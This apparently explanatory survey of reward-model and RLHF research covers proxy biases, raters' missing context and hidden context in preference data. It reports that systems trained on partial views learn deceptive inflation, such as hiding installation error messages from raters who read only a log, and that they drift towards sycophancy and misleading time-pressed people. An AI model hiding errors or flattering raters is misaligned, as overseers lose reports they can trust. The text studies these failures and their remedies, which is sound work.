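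Other rules came from how researchers had built the datasets. In PRISM, the best predictor of memorisation was which language model had written each answer. The reward models had learned to favour the style of the language models that people usually preferred, and did badly on unseen pairs in which people had rejected an answer from one of those models. In Community Alignment, the reward models did badly on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education. These people used English about as well as the others and discussed similar topics, but nearly all had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues think the reward models had memorised something specific to that group.

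A third finding is harder to explain. The reward models memorised pairs more when the person had rated one answer far above the other, but a large difference in ratings barely helped them with unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would do the reverse, recognising obvious cases by rule and memorising close ones. But if strong preferences always went with conspicuous differences, the derivation would predict good performance on unseen pairs too. The result suggests that people often strongly prefer an answer for reasons the model can't detect.

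The study's design may also contribute. For PRISM, the training loss accounted for the gap between ratings, and a loss of this kind usually favours a larger gap between scores where people's ratings differ more. That can't explain the same pattern in Community Alignment, where the researchers estimated the size of the preference afterwards from other users' ratings. Memorising close cases isn't always desirable, because people often reverse such judgements when asked again.

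The main experiments used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A shorter run on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter version gave similar results, but a much larger model might behave differently. The measured features account for only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment, and they may not cause it. For example, an answer's length might only be correlated with whatever the reward model responds to.

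### Length, formatting and agreement

Of the conspicuous properties, proxy features do the most damage in this process. They are easy to detect and often accompany a good answer, but they aren't what people want. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

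In 2,500 comparisons from the training data for several leading open reward models, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other answer had none. They chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

These tendencies are modest, but later stages of training can enlarge them even when the reward model represents the raters faithfully. Suppose a reward model learned exactly these frequencies, and two answers differ only in jargon. The score gap is log(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, in favour of jargon. A developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one would then pick the jargon every time. If the developer instead uses reinforcement learning with β = 0.1, and the system starts out equally likely to write either version, the ideal system uses jargon with odds of about 6 to 1. For list formatting, the odds are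 about 600 to 1.

To test reward models directly, Bharadwaj and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one proxy feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions to avoid mistaking the effects of rewriting for those of the feature. They made 100 pairs per feature and had three people judge each pair.

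Averaged over the five features, the amount of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with those of a strong reward model, so on average people slightly disliked what the reward model favoured. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's. That is true of the sizes of the correlations, but it leaves out the more important fact that their signs are opposite.

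How often the models contradicted people varied widely by feature. Four reward models preferred the version with list formatting in 89.5% of pairs, but most people did too, so the models contradicted the majority of judges in only about 13% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the models contradicted people more than half the time. The figure for jargon may be somewhat too high, because judges could call a tie, and the calculation counts anything short of a majority for the jargon as a preference for the plain version.

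The reward models favoured sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, which fits with Verhoeven and colleagues' finding that sycophancy contributed little to what their own reward models learned from people. Three general-purpose language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people. Developers who replace human judgements with those of such models may therefore train more sycophantic systems than human feedback would have produced.

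Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. Each question had a correct answer of about 170 words, an incorrect one of about 180 and a wordier correct one of about 480. An unbiased model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long. An older reward model built on DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, chose the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several of the newer models chose it less often when it was long, and sometimes preferred an incorrect short answer. Their developers had trained them on data selected to discourage wordiness, and had evidently overcorrected.

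Confidence is another proxy feature. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five models preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it. Adding the hedge to the correct answer reduced accuracy by 22.6% on average. A confident tone can be a useful clue, since people who know the answer tend to sound sure of it, but here it outweighed correctness in cases the models could otherwise judge.

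### Removing one bias at a time

Given how the weights update, one remedy is to add comparisons in which the rejected answer has the proxy feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had a language model add it to the rejected one, so that training on each new pair lowers the feature's weight.

After further training on these pairs, the reward models' preferences differed from people's in 32.5% of cases, down from 39.4%, and their RewardBench scores hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The reward models had been no more biased than people on these last two features, so reducing the weight given to them moved the models further from human judgement.

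Fein and colleagues edit the trained model rather than its training data. They average the model's internal representations of wordy answers, subtract the average for concise ones, and remove the resulting direction from every representation before the model computes a score. Like b_i in Im and Li's formula, this direction is a difference between averages. The method reduced the biases for length, confidence and the order of answers without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not fix sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Neither seems to lie along a single direction, perhaps because agreeing with a user is sometimes right.

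Even when a fix removes one proxy feature, another may take over. Suppose two drafts of a eulogy differ by 4 in length, 2 in how confident they sound and 1 in how well they capture the father's voice, with the same draft ahead on all three. Length then accounts for about 76% of the score gap, confidence for 19% and voice for 5%. If the developer removes length and trains again, confidence accounts for 80% of the gap and voice for 20%. Assuming the model reaches 95% on the training pairs both times, its probability of choosing correctly when only voice differs rises from 54% to 65%. But confidence now dominates the score, and the developer may not be measuring it.

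Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, report a similar shift in a real system. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning, scoring its answers with a leading open reward model and subtracting a penalty for every token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Accuracy fell from 56% to 41% on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, but stayed the same on multiple-choice questions.

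Training without the length penalty left accuracy and confidence unchanged, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that hedging takes words and reward models score a confident tone higher, so a system penalised for length drops the hedges first. That explains the rise in confidence well, but it explains the lost accuracy less obviously, since some of that loss might come from having less room to work out an answer. Sycophancy didn't change significantly, although the same team found elsewhere that it was linked to length. They examined 14,375 responses by eight language models to people who had described a quarrel online and whom other readers had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could in principle favour them.

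A fix can also look successful because of how researchers measure it. One published method fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. When Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length across a standard set of prompts fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But that correlation compares answers to different prompts, which an AI system never has to choose between.

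Suppose a reward model gives a 10-word answer to a quick factual question 6 points and a 30-word answer 0. For a harder question, it gives a 40-word answer 10 points and a 60-word answer 4. Across all four answers, the correlation between length and score is zero, but within each question the shorter answer scores 6 points higher. If a user asks the harder question and wants the full explanation, the model will still score the shorter answer higher, even though the overall correlation shows no length bias.

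Lamparth and colleagues found this kind of problem in practice. After the correction, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter answers within a prompt, and in three of them the correlation with length was larger than before. On school mathematics questions, all five models favoured longer answers, and in the four strongest this bias had grown. For one model, picking the highest-scoring of several answers gave a correct solution 3.6 percentage points less often than it did without the correction.

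They also prove, more generally, that no test on a fixed collection of answers can distinguish a fix that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected, even if the testers know the true value of every answer. The proof keeps the reward model, the fix and the test the same, and changes only the AI system that the developer is going to train. Because training builds on a system's original habits, systems that start out differently behave differently after training. The test answers needn't resemble what any of them writes by then.

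Checking whether a corrected reward model removes one bias without increasing another requires training a system with it, or using it to pick among a system's answers, and measuring what changes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting systems and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They surveyed 30 published fixes and found none that reported enough to show it had removed one bias without increasing another. Five made a system's answers worse in at least one setting, 12 improved the answers but didn't report the necessary measurements of other biases, and 13 didn't measure whether the answers improved. Even the recommended test wouldn't detect biases that nobody thought to track.

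Lu and colleagues' method strengthens something a good answer should have, a close connection to the request, so it needs no list of biases. They train a small model, the decoder, to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the answer alone, using four answers to each prompt by different writers. The answers share what the prompt asked for but differ in style, so the decoder learns to rely on what they share. The reward model's loss includes the decoder's error, which changes how strongly each comparison affects training. With this method, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

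When Lu and colleagues tested the decoder on answers people preferred and restyled versions with the same content, it rated the original as the better match to the prompt 87.7% of the time. It did no better than chance at separating preferred answers from rejected ones. The decoder can detect what an answer is about, which reward models already judge well, but not which of two relevant answers is better. It can also mislead in safety cases, because a refusal looks off-topic next to a dangerous answer that does what the user asked. Lu and colleagues therefore switch the signal off when it conflicts too strongly with the human choice.

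## What raters cannot judge because they lack context

Removing a reward model's biases brings it closer to what raters chose. But raters often choose without knowing something that would have changed their minds, and a reward model that learned from them perfectly would learn their mistakes too. A rater may lack any of four things:

- Facts about the user. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who asks "Is coffee good for you?" An answer about antioxidants and alertness looks fine to a rater who doesn't know that the user has high blood pressure.
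- Facts about the world. A summary may cite a study for a claim that the study doesn't make, and a rater who hasn't looked at the study can't tell.
- Sight of what the system did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Raters who watched it on video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, and gave it positive feedback.
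- Time or expertise. A rater may have a complete mathematical proof on the screen but be unable to follow it, or have only five minutes to read it.

These gaps need different remedies. Showing raters more of a proof doesn't help if they can't follow it, and a mathematician who could follow it still wouldn't know a user's blood pressure. (Consequences that nobody can see yet are a separate problem.)

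### How training comes to favour appearances

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what happened. They assume that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula but judge what they believe happened. If o is what the rater sees and G is the true value of what the system did, then, leaving out a constant for how noisy the choices are,

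$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}[G \mid o_A] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid o_B]\big)$$

Here E[G | o] is the value the rater expects, averaged over every situation they think could have produced what they see. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns these expected values, and training then favours whatever looks best to raters. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

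Suppose a system can summarise a long report in two ways. A correct, hedged summary is worth 0.7 to the user. A confident summary is worth 1 if right and −1 if wrong. The rater has no time to read the report but thinks confident summaries are right 90% of the time, so they value the confident summary at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and pick it. If confident summaries are right only half the time, its true value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0.

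Training then makes the mistake worse. Suppose the system starts out equally likely to write either summary, the reward model has learned the values 0.8 and 0.7, and the penalty for straying from its starting behavior has β = 0.1. After optimal training, the system writes the confident summary 73% of the time. The average value as judged by raters rises from 0.75 to 0.77, while the true average falls from 0.35 to 0.19. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if the raters share the same belief.

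By the same formula, a rater who checked every confident summary against the report would pick the hedged one 64% of the time. A rater who knows that half of all confident summaries are wrong can avoid the mistake without reading the report, because they would value a confident summary at 0 and pick the hedged one. In this example, a rater makes the right choice as long as they think a confident summary has less than an 85% chance of being correct.

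Too little trust is also a problem. Suppose confident summaries are right 95% of the time, which makes them worth 0.9, but the rater thinks they are right only 80% of the time and values them at 0.6. The rater picks the hedged summary, and the system learns to add caveats that the user would be better off without.

Lang and colleagues call the first kind of failure deceptive inflation. The trained system looks better to raters than the best possible system would, and they overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. In the second kind, overjustification, raters underestimate the trained system less than they would the best one, but it achieves less because it gives up real value to make a good impression. The researchers compare this to a student who spends a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through every detail of the week's work, when the student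 could explain it in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training on partial views makes a system worse than the best possible one, provided that the same events always look the same to the rater and the best system isn't also the one that looks best. The argument is short. For any system,

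$$\text{apparent value} - \text{true value} = \text{average overestimate} - \text{average underestimate}$$

The trained system looks better to raters than the best system but is worse. Raters must therefore overestimate the trained system more than they overestimate the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

In two examples, a system installs software while the rater reads only a log. In the first, an installation may fail, and the system can hide the error message. A rater who sees no message must guess whether the system skipped that step or hid a failure. If the rater seldom suspects hiding, a system that hides its errors scores better than one that reports them. In the second, a successful installation normally leaves no message. If the rater therefore suspects that the system skipped the step, the system learns to print a long log that the rater would prefer not to see.

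Something like deceptive inflation also happens with real language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that training a model on human feedback can make people who are short of time more likely to approve its wrong answers.

### What raters think a system can do

In the summary example, the rater's choice depends on a belief about how often the system is right. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, used videos of a simulated self-driving car to test whether such beliefs affect real choices. Before giving any feedback, one group watched the car obey traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw neither video.

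Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the driving was legal, but one clip in each pair showed a faster drive that would be dangerous if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed a slower, more cautious one. If people judged only what was on the screen, the earlier video should not have affected their choices.

People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving slightly more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). If we picked one person at random from each of these groups, the one who had seen the crashes would be the more cautious more often than the less cautious, by 31 percentage points. The control group didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

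The evidence is fairly thin. Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group after quality checks and balancing, and they counted only answers that people marked as extremely confident. Watching crashes might make people more cautious about driving in general, whatever they think of this car. But people who had seen the crashes also wrote less favourable comments about the car's own skills.

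The researchers also simulated how a rater's wrong beliefs affect the trained system. The system had to cross a grid with cliffs, and some of its moves could be random. An artificial rater compared its routes, assuming a rate of random moves that could be right or wrong. When the system made no random moves, its average return was 7.92 if the rater assumed the correct rate and 3.49 if the rater assumed 10%. When half its moves were random, its average return was −7.36 if the rater assumed the correct rate and −8.45 if the rater assumed none. The correct assumption usually gave the best result, but with 10% random moves, a rater that assumed none produced a better system (3.11) than one that assumed the correct rate (1.47).

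Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations, or showing them examples of its current behaviour between rounds of feedback. The examples have to be representative, since a developer who left out the failures could steer the ratings. This partly makes up for missing facts about the world and unseen actions, because it corrects what raters assume about things they can't check. It would lower the rater's 90% to 50%, but it wouldn't show the rater which summaries are wrong. The researchers haven't yet tested whether it leads to a better system when real people give the feedback.

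### Adding facts about the user

Many questions leave out what a rater would need to know. Malaviya and colleagues sampled 3,580 questions from five datasets that developers use to evaluate language models, and three language models classified 1,881 of them as needing more context. The researchers had language models write follow-up questions and answers for these. For a question about a five-day holiday in Switzerland, for example, the follow-ups covered the budget, preferred activities and who else was coming.

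They then compared three pairs of AI systems when nobody had the context, when only the judges had it, and when both the judges and the systems had it. Three people judged each of 100 questions for every pair and condition, which makes 2,700 judgements.

Judges agreed slightly more when they had context. The share of judgements that matched the majority rose by 3 to 5 percentage points when only the judges had the context and by 3 to 9 points when the systems had it too, but only the largest of these increases was statistically significant. Agreement remained low, at 66% to 76% across all conditions. Three people choosing at random would average 75% on this measure if they never called a tie, and 63% if they chose "A", "B" and "tie" equally often.

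Malaviya and colleagues report higher agreement, 77% to 83%, on questions where one answer met more of the user's stated needs than the other. They label these figures as human judgements, but the baseline figures in the same table come from their AI judges, so it isn't clear whose agreement rose.

Context could also change which system won. Without it, people preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash on 48.8% of questions and GPT-4o on 40.2%. Giving the context to the judges alone hardly changed this (50.5% to 40.9%). When the systems had it too, GPT-4o won by 52.8% to 33.0%. A second pair followed the same pattern, and in the third the same system stayed ahead throughout. Human judges therefore changed their preferences mainly when the answers changed. With AI judges, giving context to the judges alone reversed the order in all three pairs, although one pair had started almost level. Malaviya and colleagues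 suggest that AI judges go through the stated needs one by one, while people often call a tie when both answers are good enough.

Facts about the user may still matter to a rater despite these results. Two answers written for nobody in particular may suit a given user about equally well. Knowing more about the user then won't help the rater choose between them, but it could show that both are bad.

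*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran et al., 2025) found something similar in health and personal finance advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in these fields wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. Highly vulnerable users had several problems at once, such as debt, chronic illness and isolation. OpenAI's o3 rated the safety of each piece of advice from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a user with a given profile.

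The same advice scored about 5 (safe) for a generic user, 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, and 3 (somewhat unsafe) for highly vulnerable users. A rater who sees only the question and the answer cannot notice this difference.

Users could close some of the gap by saying more about themselves. When Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to the question, the systems adapted their advice, and its score for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4. A judge without the user's profile still rated this advice about a point too high. Even five facts left out most of a full profile, which had 14, though users would choose relevant ones. On health topics, the five facts that users said they were most likely to mention included, on average, 4.5 of the five that professionals considered most relevant.

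The exact scores are less reliable than the direction, because the researchers didn't check o3's ratings against those of human experts. A judge that is given details of somebody's debts and illness may also score sound advice lower for that reason alone.

Giving raters context therefore closes the gap in what they know about the user, as far as the context goes, but it doesn't close the other gaps. The reward model also needs the same facts to learn when a particular answer is right.

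### Checking facts about the world

Raters can look up facts about the world, but they often don't. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes from users who compared AI systems that search the web. These users preferred answers with more citations, and they favoured irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that supported the claim (weights of 0.27 and 0.29 in a statistical model of the votes). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. A system trained on such votes would learn to cite more, whether or not the sources were relevant.

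People do react to bad citations when they can spot the fault without opening the sources. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges were less likely to choose an answer when the citations in its text didn't match its reference list. They also preferred fewer but more diverse citations.

AI assistance could make the checking easier. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asking raters whether each of 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI system, was accurate. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of several raters was right 80.6% of the time. An AI system that searched the web and weighed the evidence reached 87.7%.

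The AI system was less reliable when it was unsure. The researchers had it judge every sentence many times and measured its confidence as the share of verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the AI system was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI system decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold from among those that worked best on the same sentences.

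Next, they had one group of raters work alone and showed nine others various combinations of the AI system's search results, quotations from sources, reasoning, verdict and confidence. On the 280 difficult sentences, individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help. Only the version with search results and quotations but no reasoning or verdict improved accuracy significantly, raising it to 73.3%.

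Seeing the AI system's reasoning and verdict raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to as much as 86% when the system was right, but when it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Raters who saw only search results and quotations improved to 79.3% when the system was right and did no worse than raters without help when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it wasn't, made no significant difference, and raters may have ignored them.

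When people used search results and quotations to decide the difficult sentences, and the AI system decided the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, with 29% fewer errors than the AI system made alone. Some of the improvement over 89.3% probably came from practice, since many of these raters had taken part in earlier rounds. In a later round, experienced raters without help brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%.

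This kind of assistance is meant to fill gaps in raters' knowledge of the world, and it saves them time because someone else has already done the searching. It gives them no information about the user, and it can't reveal a hidden error message unless the assistant has access to the system's actions.

### Time, practice and expertise

Individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in the later round. By then, quotations no longer improved raters' accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI system's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues conclude that developers must keep adapting the assistance as raters improve.

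They attribute the increase to practice, but the raters also seem to have slowed down. The raters completed about 25 ratings per hour in the first round and 13 in the later one, although the second figure averages groups with and without help. Spending more time on each sentence may therefore explain part of the gain. The experiment didn't vary time separately, so it can't isolate the effect of extra time.

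Earlier attempts to help raters find errors also had mixed results, according to Jain and colleagues' review. CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out errors in AI outputs, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. Debates between AI systems helped human judges only when the systems knew something the judges didn't.

Expert raters are another remedy. *SciArena* (2025) analysed votes on answers to questions about scientific literature. Unlike Search Arena users, these voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and supported the claim. Length also affected their choices less (a weight of 0.141, compared with 0.33 on Search Arena). People who ask such questions may know the field and check the sources, but expertise may not fully explain the results because the questions also differ.

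Expertise helps raters judge outputs that a layperson can't follow, and experts know facts about the world that others would have to look up. But experts are harder to find, and Kempermann and colleagues used an AI judge partly because experts would have needed extensive training to rate advice consistently. Experts also still lack context about the user. A doctor who reads an answer about coffee, for example, doesn't know whether the user who asked has high blood pressure.

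### Showing raters what the system did

The most direct way to deal with hidden actions is to show raters the commands that a system ran and the web pages that it opened, as well as its final answer. But a log can have thousands of lines, and raters may not have the time or expertise to read it all. Lang and colleagues mention the compromise of combining a few expensive judgements based on everything the system did with many cheap ones based on a partial view. They also suggest letting raters question the system about what it did, though nobody yet knows how to make sure that its answers reflect the information it has.

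Another approach is to correct for what raters believe about the things they can't see. If a developer knows that a rater took a silent log for a successful installation, the developer can infer that the rater was approving of the success rather than the silence. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated versions of their software examples, using an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF didn't find the best behaviour in any of the four. When the reward model took the rater's beliefs into account, training found it in three, although the researchers attributed one of these successes to luck.

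Their theory explains why the method can fail even with perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the system suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two cases. More comparisons cannot show how much the rater would mind the suppression. When the choices are enough to determine the values, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in what the reward model learns.

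In practice, nobody knows a rater's beliefs in such detail, and people don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré therefore propose describing a belief by a few features that matter to the rater, such as whether the robot hand is holding the ball. If a rater approves because they think the hand is holding the ball, the developer can then reward actual grasping. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to work out which features a rater believes are present, but they have developed only the theory and haven't tested it on human feedback.

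## What is lost when the situation behind a judgement is not recorded

On a weekday morning, Ana asks a chatbot how her pension works. It shows her a short answer and a full one, and she picks the short one because she has a train to catch. On Sunday evening, she asks a similar question and picks the full answer. She knew what she wanted both times, but the developer stores only the questions, the answers and her choices. Without a record of her circumstances, her choices look contradictory in the reward model's training data.

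*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't among the reward model's inputs. Ana's train is one example. The rater's identity is another, since developers usually pool judgements anonymously. The instructions are also hidden context if some raters are told to look for the most helpful answer and others for the least harmful one.

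### What the reward model learns instead

A reward model that has no information about the situation must give each answer one score for all situations. Suppose answer A is three lines long, and answer B is a full explanation that opens with a short summary. For the 60% of people who only want the three lines, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9. For the other 40%, A is worth 0 and B is worth 1.

A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model scores it log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, above B. But as in Casper and colleagues' example, the losing answer is worth more on average, with B at 0.94 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1) and A at 0.60. With β = 0.1, optimal training would take a system from writing A half the time to writing it about 98% of the time.

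Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general rule for how standard preference learning combines situations. It ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average chance of beating the alternatives:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ preferred to } b)$$

Here n is the number of answers. The proof uses the fact that, ignoring a small penalty on large scores, training adjusts each answer's score until its predicted total of wins equals its total in the data. An answer with more wins therefore needs a higher score.

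The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model that can give any answer any score, and comparisons that cover every pair equally often. The last assumption matters in practice because an answer's Borda count depends on which other answers people compared it with. Suppose the data also includes answer C, a rambling version of B. The 60% rank the answers A, B, C, and the 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, for a Borda count of 0.6. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for a Borda count of 0.7. The model now scores B about 0.3 above A, although 60% of people still prefer A to B.

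Borda count is a voting rule under which voters can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 0.4 and A would be first again. Raters who want to influence an AI system could do the same.

### When Borda count and average value agree

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the two rankings agree when hidden context acts like ordinary noise, shifting the value of every answer independently and with the same distribution. Given enough data, a rater's occasional carelessness would do little harm if it affected all answers equally. The rankings can differ when the situation affects some answers, such as A, much more than others.

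Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the average values from comparisons alone. For example, suppose B were worth only 0.01 to the 40%, instead of 1. Its average value would drop to 0.54, below A's 0.60, but everyone would still make the same choices.

One example is a chatbot that helps school students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave out the grant, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who depend on it.

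The average may not always be the better standard. Averaging treats one person's 1 as equal to another's, and it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge could be dangerous. Borda count limits that influence by replacing each person's value for an answer with that answer's rank among the alternatives. But developers who use the Bradley-Terry formula get Borda count whether or not they intended to.

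### Learning a range of values

Siththaranjan and colleagues' partial remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible values. In one version, the model outputs an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, and predicts

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the other version, the model spreads probability over a fixed list of possible values. Both versions train on the same comparisons as an ordinary reward model.

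The three answers above show how choices can reveal a spread that nobody recorded. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, while B always beats C. Single scores can't reproduce this pattern, and the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 42%, 78% and 82%. A distributional model can match it by giving A a wide spread and the other two narrow ones. (With A and B alone, any spread would fit the 60%, so the method needs varied comparisons.)

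The model can then estimate how much hidden context a whole dataset contains. The measure, r², is the share of the variation in value that the answers themselves account for, and the rest comes from hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on HH-RLHF, in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In the version with an average and a spread, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness half, 0.77 for the harmlessness half and 0.53 for both together, so the model detected the mixture without being given that information. The version with a fixed list gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Since 0.53 was the result for the mixture in one version and for harmlessness alone in the other, r² is only useful for comparing datasets under the same version.

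A developer can also use the spread to choose cautiously, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the value that an answer exceeds 99% of the time, which for a normal distribution is μ − 2.33σ. An answer with an average of 1 and a spread of 1 then scores −1.33, while one with an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2 scores 0.33, so the developer would choose the second answer despite its lower average.

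They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an AI system into giving harmful help. For each prompt, each reward model scored a safe response and a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The fixed-list model did so 32.1% of the time without the cautious score and 13.4% with it. The other version improved less, from 30.5% to 20.3%. The fixed-list model's accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was 66.2% with or without the cautious score, 2 points below the ordinary model's.

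These results concern reward models, which the researchers didn't use to train a chatbot. Even with better training, a cautious system would still give everyone the same answer. In the pension example it would favour B, which serves nobody badly. To give Ana three lines on Monday and an explanation on Sunday, the system needs information about which day it is.

### How much people differ

How much is lost depends on how often people's wishes conflict. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues collected ratings from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants typed their own prompts and used a slider to rate each answer from up to four language models. Many conversations were about values or controversial subjects because the researchers asked for those topics.

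In the US sample, even the most popular model was the favourite in only 45% of the conversations it took part in, compared with 25% if people chose among four at random. Rankings also varied by region. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this variation is probably chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people gave noisy rankings. But people also disagreed when they had typed nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", so differences in topic don't fully explain the disagreement.

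In a simulation, random groups of 100 people each chose one model for everybody. Groups of white Americans seemed to choose better for the US population as a whole than representative groups did, but non-white people were worse off. A good average can hide a loss to a minority, as in the Pell Grant example.

Raters disagree less on some subjects. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement of about 65% between raters on ordinary comparisons. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), raters judging how AI agents handled private information agreed on 78.1% of pairs.

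Some preferences are lost because none of the answers on offer expresses them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of the message "I'm struggling with a loss." One user who sends it would want a reply that draws on their faith, and another would want a secular one. If every candidate reply is secular, the data can't show that the first user wanted a religious one.

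Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between answers to everyday requests, with each answer reflecting different values, such as tradition or secular reasoning. Choices varied widely within every country. Nearly all the answers that 21 language models wrote in English leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression, and the models' answers covered the positions of only 41% of participants.

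Sampling the same model four times, as developers often do to get candidates for comparison, produced at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking it to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. Models fine-tuned on the more varied sets moved towards whichever values the researchers had chosen, winning about 70% to 90% of comparisons with the original model. Models fine-tuned on ordinary sets won little more than half. An AI judge chose between the answers throughout, so the experiment shows that the varied sets made these preferences learnable, but not how well a model would learn them from people.

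Zhang and colleagues then used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study disagreement directly.

### One person in different situations

Ana's two choices about her pension are a different problem from disagreement between people. Suppose she makes ten such comparisons, six in a hurry and four at leisure, and picks the short answer only when she is in a hurry. This gives the same gap of 0.41 as ten people, six of whom always want short answers. The two cases look the same in an anonymous dataset.

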